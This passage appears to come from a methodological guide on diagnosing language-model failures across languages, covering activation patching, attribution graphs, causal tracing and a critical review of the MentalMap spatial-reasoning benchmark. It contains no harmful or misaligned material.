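Activation patching needs two runs, one in which the model succeeds and one in which it fails. Researchers save the activations from the successful run, which is called the donor. They then repeat the failing run but replace its activations at one layer and token with the saved ones, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual. The normalised effect is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

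normalised effect = (patched − failing) ÷ (successful − failing)

The three quantities can be accuracies or the probability of the right answer. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the successful result.

The experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* provide an example. Gemma 3 4B answered multiple-choice reading questions in pairs of languages, and the researchers kept questions that it got right in one language and wrong in the other. Accuracy was 0.87 in the successful runs and 0.10 in the failing ones. Patching the last token of the prompt at layer 17 of 34 raised it to 0.71:

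(0.71 − 0.10) ÷ (0.87 − 0.10) = 0.79

When the donor was a successful run on a different question, accuracy rose to only 0.26, a normalised effect of 0.21. This control matters because the failing runs were chosen for their wrong answers, so any change that made the model guess at random among four options would raise accuracy to 0.25 and, by this formula, recover about a fifth of the difference.

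The remaining effect came from the content of the question, but this doesn't mean that the fault was in layer 17. After the patch, the model gave the donor's answer 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a patch one layer earlier. The patch probably delivered a finished answer. A patch to this token in the last layer would always deliver one, because the model computes its output from those activations. Researchers therefore look for the earliest layer at which a patch works. The information has reached the token by that layer, but other layers and tokens may have produced it.

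A patch can also change something other than the ability in question. In the same study, the model translated sentences into various languages, with donors that had translated into English. Between layers 15 and 16, the patch's gain in textual overlap with the correct English translation jumped from about 8 points to 28.5 on a 100-point scale. The gain was the same whether the donor had translated the same sentence or an unrelated one, so the patch had supplied the language and nothing about the sentence. The content began to transfer one layer later. Someone who had used only matching donors could easily have mistaken the change of language for a repair of the translation.

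A patch that has no effect is weak evidence that the patched location is irrelevant, because the missing information may be spread over several tokens or layers. Gopal and colleagues rarely changed an answer by patching one layer. When they patched both names and the question mark across layers 12 to 17, they corrected 50% of the failures with Marathi questions, 60% with Hindi and 71% with English, although they had only 12 to 24 suitable test items per language. To test whether the original activations were necessary, they also patched from failing runs into successful ones, which made the successful runs worse.

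### Drawing a path

An attribution graph is an attempt to trace the whole route from the prompt to the answer. Harrasse and colleagues first trained a cross-layer transcoder, an approximate copy of the model's feed-forward networks made of features that are easier to interpret. Each feature becomes active in response to some pattern at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. For two features A and B, they calculated

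influence of A on B = sum over layers of (what A adds there) × (how that reaches B) × (what B responds to)

The middle term comes from the original model, with its attention patterns and other nonlinear steps frozen at their values for that prompt. Freezing them makes the contributions easy to add up, but it also means each graph describes a single prompt. The researchers then pruned each graph, keeping the features that accounted for 80% of the effect on the answer and the connections that accounted for 95%.

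The graphs again showed shared features in the middle layers and features specific to one language in the late layers. Some of these late features were active on more than half of all tokens in their language. To test the graphs, Harrasse and colleagues set the late features for one language to zero and added those of another. The right word in the new language then rose considerably in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only after further changes, so the graphs evidently captured some of the mechanism but not all of it.

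An approximate copy may also leave out the part that controls the behavior being studied. *Language Defaults Before Content* used a similar tool, the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of features. The reconstruction was 90–96% accurate for Gemma but only 26–55% for Llama 3.1 8B. Even in Gemma, adding or removing selected features never made the model switch to English, although patching whole activations at the same layers did in most cases. The features poorly represented the direction that controlled the switch.

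### Where multilingual failures seem to arise

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, tested two older models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, on 2,619 facts and examined those that a model knew in English but got wrong in another language. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. Typically, the right answer rose in the ranking through the middle layers, in an internal form close to English, and the wrong one overtook it in the last few layers, where the model converts its answer into the language of the question.

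The same rise in the middle layers occurred when the model answered correctly. The two cases differed only in the last layers, which supports the claim that the answer is lost in conversion. The logit lens only reads activations, so Wang and colleagues also intervened. For each language, they fitted a linear function to correctly answered questions and used it to replace the last part of the computation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

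In both models, the shortcut removed about 15% of all errors. The errors counted include facts the models also missed in English, which better conversion couldn't have corrected, so the shortcut probably fixed a larger share of the conversion errors.

Other research puts the problem earlier. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely recall a fact consistently when they fail to match the names of the people or places involved across languages. *PolyFact* (2026) summarises the evidence as pointing to failures at both stages, converting a question into the model's shared internal form and converting the answer back out of it.

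The work on names in two scripts also points to an earlier stage. Patching had its largest effect at the second name in the middle layers of Qwen, and by layers 18 to 20 of 28 it had little effect there. This needn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because their models had to produce a name in another language, whereas Qwen had to answer A or B, which requires no conversion between languages. A failure may arise at whichever stage the task makes difficult.

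None of these studies examined failures that occur in every language, because they all needed a condition in which the model succeeded.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar combination of shared processing and uneven results for failures that depend on the prompt. When asked for the opposites of the same words, Llama 3.1 8B could be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another. The researchers applied the logit lens to individual attention heads and found some whose output described the task, with words such as "opposite" and "reverse". Across 17 tasks, prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave examples shared 73% of these heads.

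In prompts that failed, fewer of these heads were active, and their output was weaker. When Yang and colleagues replaced that output with an amplified version of the average output from successful prompts, some of the failures disappeared. In a related test, the heads' activity recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, which suggests that weak heads are an important cause of failure in some tasks and a minor one in others. However, the researchers had to amplify the output, and enough amplification might also overcome failures that have another cause.

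Some of the failures came from a competing task. After the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile" with its country, America, instead of its manufacturer, Dodge. The heads for naming a country were more active than usual, and those for naming a producer were less active. This description of the mechanism is useful, but I would still count the ambiguous North Korea example as a fault in the prompt.

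### A failure in one language and a failure in all

Suppose a model fails the coat problem only in Bengali. If copying middle-layer activations from the English run into the Bengali run produces $60, the later layers can evidently give the right answer in Bengali, and the fault probably lies in how the model reads the Bengali text. If copying works only in layers near the end, the fault is more likely in how the model converts its answer into Bengali.

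When the model answers $55 in all eight languages, none of the eight versions can serve as a donor, because copying activations from one failing run to another leaves the answer at $55. Researchers need a run that succeeds because something other than the language has changed, such as an English version stating that the price after the first discount is $80. The table shows the results they could expect in idealised cases from patching the middle layers after the model has read the problem.

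| Intervention | Only Bengali is misread | One defect affects all eight languages | The model misreads each language in its own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from the ordinary English run | $60 in Bengali | $55 everywhere | $55 everywhere |
| Copy from an English run that states the $80 price | $60 in Bengali | $60 everywhere | $60 everywhere |
| Neutralise the features behind the English error, in every language | Not possible, as English has no error | $60 everywhere | $60 in English at most |

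Donor activations that repair the failure in every language therefore do not establish a shared defect, because they can also do this by replacing eight separate misreadings. The test in the last row is more informative because it checks whether a cause found in one language also operates in the others.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study grammar. They found a direction in the activations for one language that controls, for example, whether the model continues with "is" or "are", then changed the same direction in other languages. Across fifteen languages and four models, the effect transferred much better than in controls with unrelated words, and it was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Even a shared mechanism may therefore affect some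 languages more than others.

Another weakness of patching from a helpful prompt is that it also copies the help that prompt gives. If the original question omitted "the reduced price" and the donor's question included it, the patch would supply the missing information. A sound model would then look repaired, so patching can't show that a test item is fair.

Researchers could also test whether the patch copies a method or just an answer by using a donor problem about a $200 coat, for which the right answer is $120. If the patched model outputs $120, the patch copied the answer, whereas an output of $60 would mean it copied something more general, such as the instruction to apply the discounts in turn.

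In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) had a model translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French while they inserted averaged activations from translations of "mill" between other languages. The model could then produce *moulin*, French for "mill", so the activations carried a meaning that wasn't tied to the languages they came from. They also read the outputs and found that some apparent improvements in translation were changes in behaviour. For instance, the model might now translate the French *coin* as "corner" when it had previously copied the word, though it may have been able to translate it all along.

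### A successful repair doesn't locate the fault

Research on editing facts in models suggests that a repair can work in a different place from the fault. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a prompt, for example by adding noise to the name of its subject, and then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which bring back the right answer. They can then edit the weights at that place to change the fact.

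According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the layer causal tracing identifies is largely unrelated to the layer where editing works best. *KnowledgeDebugger* also found that the identified layer changed with the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, causal tracing identified layers 16, 12 and 20 in three different sentences. The results tended to fall in the same region, so the method may still help find a range of layers.

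Later work suggests that how well causal tracing predicts the best layers to edit depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in hidden words. In LLaDA, the layers that causal tracing identified were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked well across a much wider range of layers. Two other methods identified the same location as causal tracing in both models, so inaccurate tracing is unlikely to explain the difference.

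Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given place in the model. In an example where the usual evidence for a location looked strong, the best edits at random places could work as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

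The study of names in two scripts shows the same problem. Gopal and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations at the second name in layers 12 to 17, and the model's recognition of matching Devanagari names rose from 6.5% to 33.5% on new items. But adding a constant to the final output raised it almost as much, to 31.2%, with a similar rate of false matches. The vector also raised recognition of Latin names from 34.0% to 62.9%. It seems mainly to have made the model more likely to answer yes, which researchers could do either in the middle layers or at the final output.

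In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues gave a model extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German and found that its features changed most in the late layers. They take the changed features as a sign of what the model had handled poorly. That is a reasonable first guess, but training may also change late layers because changing them is an easy way to change the output.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

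A circuit is a set of model parts that together produce a behaviour. If two attention heads can each produce the $55 answer, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the error but is incomplete. Pruning makes incomplete circuits more likely, because different small sets of features may each account for 80% of an effect.

The overlap researchers find also depends on how they identify heads. The 73% overlap between prompt styles applies to heads whose output describes the task in words. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that identified heads by their effect on the answer and found mostly different ones for instructions and for examples. Both results can be true of the same model. Anyone who claims that a failure persists because two prompts use the same mechanism should therefore specify which parts are the same and how much of the behaviour they explain.

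Methods based on interpretable features have further problems. Boguraev and colleagues cite studies in which these methods gave different features when researchers repeated the training, and found apparently meaningful features even in untrained models. The team instead searched for directions that control a specific behaviour. Their controls with random labels were a sensible precaution, because a flexible enough search may find a direction that changes almost any output.

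### Signs of failure that successes share

A pattern found in nearly all failures may be just as common in successes. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions without using the obvious word, such as naming the capital of France without saying "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 624 of 2,500 cases.

The attention that an instruction draws to the word it forbids doesn't help to explain why some cases fail. The model's attention heads gave more weight to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. About 24% of the cases with this pattern failed, slightly less than the 25% in the whole set.

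A more useful sign was that the forbidden word was more probable with the instruction than without it. This happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. About 41% of the cases with this sign failed, so it is a risk factor, but most failures didn't show it.

The first version of the study lacked the comparison with successes. Rana has since corrected this and several technical errors, including one in which activations changed by earlier patches contaminated later ones. A simple safeguard is to patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing.

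In Rana's patching experiments, copying activations from a run without the instruction into one with it had almost no effect before layer 18. In the last layer, it raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 in successes and lowered it in failures. But patching the last layer effectively replaces the output with that of the other run, so the 0.38 is mostly just the difference between the two runs. The small effects in early layers don't mean that the instruction had no influence there, since later layers could still get it from other tokens.

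### Data or architecture?

Locating a defect inside the model doesn't show whether it came from the training data or the architecture. Suppose researchers establish that a few heads in layer 15 add the two percentages in the coat problem. Different training text might have taught the same heads a correct method, or the architecture might make that method hard to learn from any text. The activations would look the same in both cases.

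Harrasse and colleagues found shared multilingual processing even without English, which shows that a dominant language isn't necessary. They therefore describe it as an architectural property. But their models were all transformers that learned several languages by predicting the next token, so the cause could also be the training objective or the multilingual data. Their four-layer models didn't show the rise in shared features towards the middle layers, which they attribute to the models' small size. Those models were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, so size may not be the only reason.

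Training data affects how well each language uses the model's shared processing. Körner and colleagues examined 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved during training. Shared representations of meaning appeared early, but languages with more training text were better aligned with them. In the last tenth of training, the developers added more high-quality text and translations between many pairs of languages, and word translation improved, particularly for languages with less text, such as Estonian and Finnish. The timing suggests that the new data helped, but several things changed at once and the model had also trained for longer.

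Researchers would need a training experiment, like those with small bilingual models, to find out why the heads in layer 15 add percentages. If a model trained on corrected discount problems answers $60, researchers can look inside it to check whether the faulty heads have disappeared or another part of the model now overrides them.

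## How well does a published inference of this kind hold up?

In May 2026, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* introduced MentalMap, a benchmark that tests whether language models can work out the layout of a home from a written description. Like the evaluator with the coat problem, the paper argues from a failure that recurred in eight languages. It makes a good case study because it gives enough detail for readers to check each step and names experiments that could prove it wrong.

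### Six levels and eight languages

The descriptions come from 100 computer-generated homes. The researchers wrote templates in English, and professional translators put them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German. A different native speaker then checked each translation. As a control, the researchers also presented the scenes as structured text instead of ordinary sentences.

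Thirteen models attempted 39 kinds of task at six levels, sometimes answering directly and sometimes after an instruction to think step by step. The table shows the results for one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. (Level 5 gives partial credit.)

| Level | What the model must do | Average of eight languages | Structured text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report single facts about the scene | 71.6% | 94.7% |
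| 1 | Relate an object to one nearby object | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | Combine facts about several objects | 36.5% | 47.8% |
| 3 | Work out directions from a new viewpoint | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| 4 | Keep track of the scene as things move | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| 5 | Write out the whole scene as a graph | 62.8% | 72.6% |

The paper's main finding is a drop in accuracy at level 3, which it calls a cliff. Every model that scored above 40% at level 0 lost more than half of that accuracy at level 3.

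The researchers then gave questions from levels 3 and 4 to at least three native speakers of each language. The speakers saw the same text as the models and could not take notes. They scored 0% on level 3 in every language, and between 35% and 45% on level 4.

The researchers argue that fluent people should fail the same questions as the models if text is the obstacle, but not if the models merely lack an ability. People failed in all eight languages, which the researchers say rules out language-specific explanations. They suggest that working out a scene from words alone overloads working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

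### The best evidence is the structured text

The structured-text control is more informative than the comparison among the eight languages. For the eleven models with level 0 results, average accuracy on single facts was 53% in the eight languages and 86% in structured text, so ordinary sentences evidently made simple facts much harder to find. But at level 3, the twelve models with results in both forms averaged 13.7% in the eight languages and 14.7% in structured text.

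If trouble with reading sentences were the main cause of the level 3 failures, structured text should have helped there too. The control is therefore a discriminating variation, and its results count against that explanation for most of the models. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 29.3% at level 3 in structured text but averaged 8.7% in the eight languages. But structured text is still text, so the control can't show that text itself is the obstacle.

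### The failure was less constant than it sounds

The rule that models keep less than half of their level 0 accuracy holds for averages across languages, but not for every language. In Korean, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.4% on single facts and 29.4% on viewpoint questions, so it kept 71%. DeepSeek in Arabic and Gemma 2 9B in German also kept more than half. The paper has no level 0 results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so nobody can check the rule for them.

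The location of the sharp drop in scores is also debatable. DeepSeek's score fell most between levels 1 and 2, before any question involved a new viewpoint. The levels use different scoring rules, so a drop from one to the next is hard to interpret.

Some models' scores varied a great deal between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.3% at level 3 in English and 1.3% in Korean. At level 4, its score fell from 61.2% in English to 4.0% in German, where the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.4%. Gemini's German is unlikely to be that bad. Its replies may have been cut off, or the scoring program may have failed to read them. Looking at the replies could show whether either happened.

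The strangest results come from a yes-or-no task about rotation in level 3. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-7B passed it 90% of the time in English, 16.7% in Arabic and at most 3.3% in the other six languages. SmolLM2, the smallest model, scored 100% in Arabic and Thai and almost zero in the other languages, even though it got only about a third of the single facts right in Arabic and Thai.

If half the correct answers were yes and half were no, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. Scores near 0% and 100% suggest that nearly all the questions have the same reference answer, or that the scoring program recognises only one. Either way, the task would mostly measure which answer a model tends to give in each language. The researchers noticed problems with this task and recalculated the level 3 scores without it. Scores fell by 3 points on average, and 69 of 72 combinations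 of model and language still scored below half their level 0 score. So the low scores don't depend on this task, but it makes comparisons between languages unreliable.

The paper also says that the cliff persists across prompting strategies. In English, asking models to think step by step raised DeepSeek's level 3 score from 10.2% to 42.7% and Llama's by 14 points, but lowered GPT-4o's by 4 and Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. The main results seem to average the two kinds of prompt, since they give DeepSeek 26.4% in English, halfway between its two scores. Much of DeepSeek's failure therefore came from having to answer immediately. A cause that acted on every model in the same way would not explain why the instruction helped some models and hurt others.

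The thirteen models don't include the strongest of late 2026, so the results can't show whether those still fail these questions.

### Why did people score zero?

A score of 0% in every language is a floor effect, so it can't show that the eight versions were equally hard. Level 4 scores were above the floor and fairly similar across languages, but the researchers found the cliff at a different level.

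The samples were also small. If 60% of Thai speakers could answer at least some of the level 3 questions, three random speakers would still all score zero about 6% of the time. The combined result is much stronger, because at least 24 people scored zero. These questions were nearly impossible under the test conditions, but the text may not have been the reason.

People may well have given up on questions they could have answered, because switching perspective while reading takes time and effort, and the sample deliberately favoured harder questions. They could skip a question, skipped questions counted as wrong, and the paper doesn't report how many they skipped.

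Another possible cause is the scoring. The level 3 questions for people included the yes-or-no task about rotation. If 24 people each guessed on just one such question, the chance that all were wrong is about one in 17 million. So people must have skipped these questions, shared a misunderstanding, or given answers that the program wrongly rejected. Someone could check in an afternoon by reading their typed answers.

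When competent people all fail a test, the first explanation to consider is that the test is faulty. The researchers compared only two explanations, that the models lacked ability and that the medium was an obstacle. Faulty questions would also explain why people and models both fail in every language.

The researchers didn't test people on levels 0 to 2 either, so we can't tell whether people's performance dropped sharply at level 3 or they struggled with the format throughout. The models also did better than people at level 3, with GPT-4o averaging 29.3%.

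### Is text the obstacle?

Every MentalMap question was in text, so the results can't separate an obstacle in the medium from a weakness in the models' spatial reasoning.

Older research on people gives some reason to doubt that text alone is enough to cause the failure. In four experiments, Taylor and Tversky (1992), *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, had people read about an environment either as a route through it or as an overview, then answer questions that required inference. People answered just as quickly and accurately from the other perspective as from the one they had read. MentalMap's questions may be harder because they can involve many objects and several steps, but then those features would contribute to the difficulty along with the text.

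Working memory is also a doubtful explanation for the models' failures. A model can attend to every word of the description while it answers, and people apparently had the description on the screen too, so neither had to memorise the scene. Both had to keep track of their intermediate conclusions, but a model does this differently from a person. Even if working memory explains the human failures, the models may have failed for another reason, since the same effect can have different causes (Mill's "plurality of causes").

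*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) provides a candidate. An, Yang and colleagues wrote three kinds of spatial task separately in English, Chinese and Arabic, and made the models choose an answer without writing any steps. On the task of tracking which way someone faces after several turns, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is also in MentalMap, scored 26–28% in all three languages, close to guessing. Linear probes found almost no information about the direction in any layer, although they could partly recover positions and coordinates in the other two tasks.

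If a model doesn't keep track of which way someone is facing, it will fail many viewpoint questions in every language, whatever the limits of human memory. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and the models tested were small and had to answer immediately. But a failure to track direction fits the MentalMap results at least as well as working memory does, and it predicts that some models will improve when they can write down the direction after each turn.

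### The tests that the researchers planned

MentalMap plans two further tests, one in which models and people can take notes and another in which they see the home as a floor plan. It predicts that notes will raise the models' level 3 scores from about 14% to between 35% and 50%, while scores at levels 0 to 2 will change by no more than 5 points. For floor plans it predicts 40–55%. Publishing such figures in advance is good practice because it makes the explanation easier to refute.

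The table shows roughly what four explanations predict.

| Explanation of the level 3 failures | If they can take notes in words | If they see a floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory is too limited | Models and people improve | Models and people improve |
| Words are a poor medium for layouts | Little change | Models and people improve |
| Models can't work out a new viewpoint | Only people improve | Only people improve |
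| The questions or the scoring are faulty | Neither improves much | Neither improves much |

Testing with notes is more useful than testing with a floor plan, because notes in words reduce the load on working memory without changing the medium. If they are enough to remove the failure, text can't be what prevents success. A floor plan changes the medium and also reduces what people and models have to keep in mind, so it can't show which of the two caused the failure.

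Thinking step by step already lets a model take notes, but across the twelve models with results, it raised level 3 scores in English by only about 5 points on average, far less than the 20 to 35 points the researchers expect from notes. A well-designed notepad might do better than a general instruction to think. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) found that switching from prose to explicit layouts, such as grids, improved accuracy by up to 42% on one benchmark, though by only 5% and 8% on two others. Those grids are also written in text, so the kind of text matters a great deal for some spatial problems.

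The floor-plan test could easily mislead. *SpatialText* (2026) points out that tasks with images mix spatial reasoning with visual recognition, so a model may fail because it misreads the picture. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, show how large this problem can be. They gave seven open models puzzles about drawing a path through a grid under certain rules, and changed how the grid was drawn without changing the puzzle.

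Qwen 3.5 397B solved 14.4% of the puzzles from the original drawing, 38.0% from text, and 48.4% from a drawing that included coordinates and labels in place of symbols. Whether images or text seems to be the obstacle therefore depends on which drawing is compared with the text. In the original drawing, the model correctly identified only 48% of the end points. Two weaker models, including Gemma 3 27B, solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles with every drawing, so a floor-plan test that didn't help them would provide little evidence about the medium.

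Some studies already compare text with images. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) presents many of its spatial tasks in both forms, a comparison that MentalMap lacks. *OmniView-Space* (2026) reports an average of 53.9% when its model reasoned with maps drawn as images and 46.3% when it reasoned with text only. The largest gains, of 16 to 19 points, were on two benchmarks that require changes of viewpoint or structured spatial relations. This fits the idea that pictures help, but the researchers had trained the model to use such maps, so the result doesn't show that text held back untrained models.

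### An order of work

The problems with MentalMap suggest an order for investigating a persistent failure. The early steps take little effort, and an error missed there can make the later steps useless.

1. Audit the test items. Competent people should try the items that every model fails, with enough time and with paper, and someone should read their answers as well as the scores. It also helps to work out what a model would score by always giving the same answer. In MentalMap, this would probably have exposed the rotation task.

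2. Measure agreement item by item. The evaluator should report each language and prompt separately, use items on which scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and count how often the wrong answers match. MentalMap compares average scores, so it can't show whether a model fails the same homes and questions in Korean as in English.

3. List the rivals that survive. The list should include at least one fault in the test, one in the model's computation and one in its training. The structured-text control removes difficulty with sentences as the main cause for most models, but leaves all four explanations in the table above.

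4. Choose a discriminating variation, and write down what each rival predicts before running it.

5. Intervene on the suspected cause, in the training data or inside the model, and check that the failure disappears on new items too.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) is a useful example of the fourth step. It found a difference between spatial and symbolic tasks, which could have come from the spatial content or from the spatial tasks being harder or needing more steps. To test whether the spatial content was responsible, it compared tasks that needed the same number of steps and crossed spatial demands with visual content in a factorial design. Its text versions of mental rotation and paper folding all had four balanced options, the same prompt template and the same scoring, and a program verified the answers. Balanced options would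 have prevented a model from scoring 100% on MentalMap's rotation task by always saying yes.

An and colleagues' results show why researchers should examine a model's internals last. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 0% and 4% on all their tasks in all three languages. Guessing would give about 25% on the direction task, so the model probably failed to give answers in a form the scoring program accepted. Probes found information about positions and coordinates in its activations, much as they did in Qwen's. A researcher who skipped the audit might have spent months looking for where Llama loses this information instead of first changing the answer format.

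They also found that the features that most influenced the answers overlapped much less between languages than the features that were merely active. A model with similar scores in English and Arabic may therefore reach its answers in partly different ways.

### What each claim needs

Researchers' explanations for persistent failures require very different amounts of evidence. For each common claim, the table lists the least evidence that would support it and the evidence MentalMap provides.

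| Claim | Least evidence needed | What MentalMap provides |
|---|---|---|
| "It's not a language problem" | Audited items, scores away from the floor, and the same items failing in unrelated languages more often than their difficulty predicts | A good control with structured text, but no comparison of items, and large differences between languages for some models |
| "Text is the obstacle" | The same items in text and in another medium, with a check that the model can read the other medium | A planned test |
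| "It's a reasoning defect" | Proof that the model has read the relevant facts in the items it fails, and further failures on new items by another author | High scores on single facts in structured text, but not for the same items |
| "It's an architectural limit" | Different architectures trained on the same data, with only one of them failing even after suitable training, or a mathematical proof that the architecture can't do the task | Similar failures in thirteen models, with neither their data nor their architecture controlled |
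| "It's a data problem" | The same architecture trained on different data, with the failure disappearing | Weaker scores in Arabic and Thai, which would fit a shortage of training text |
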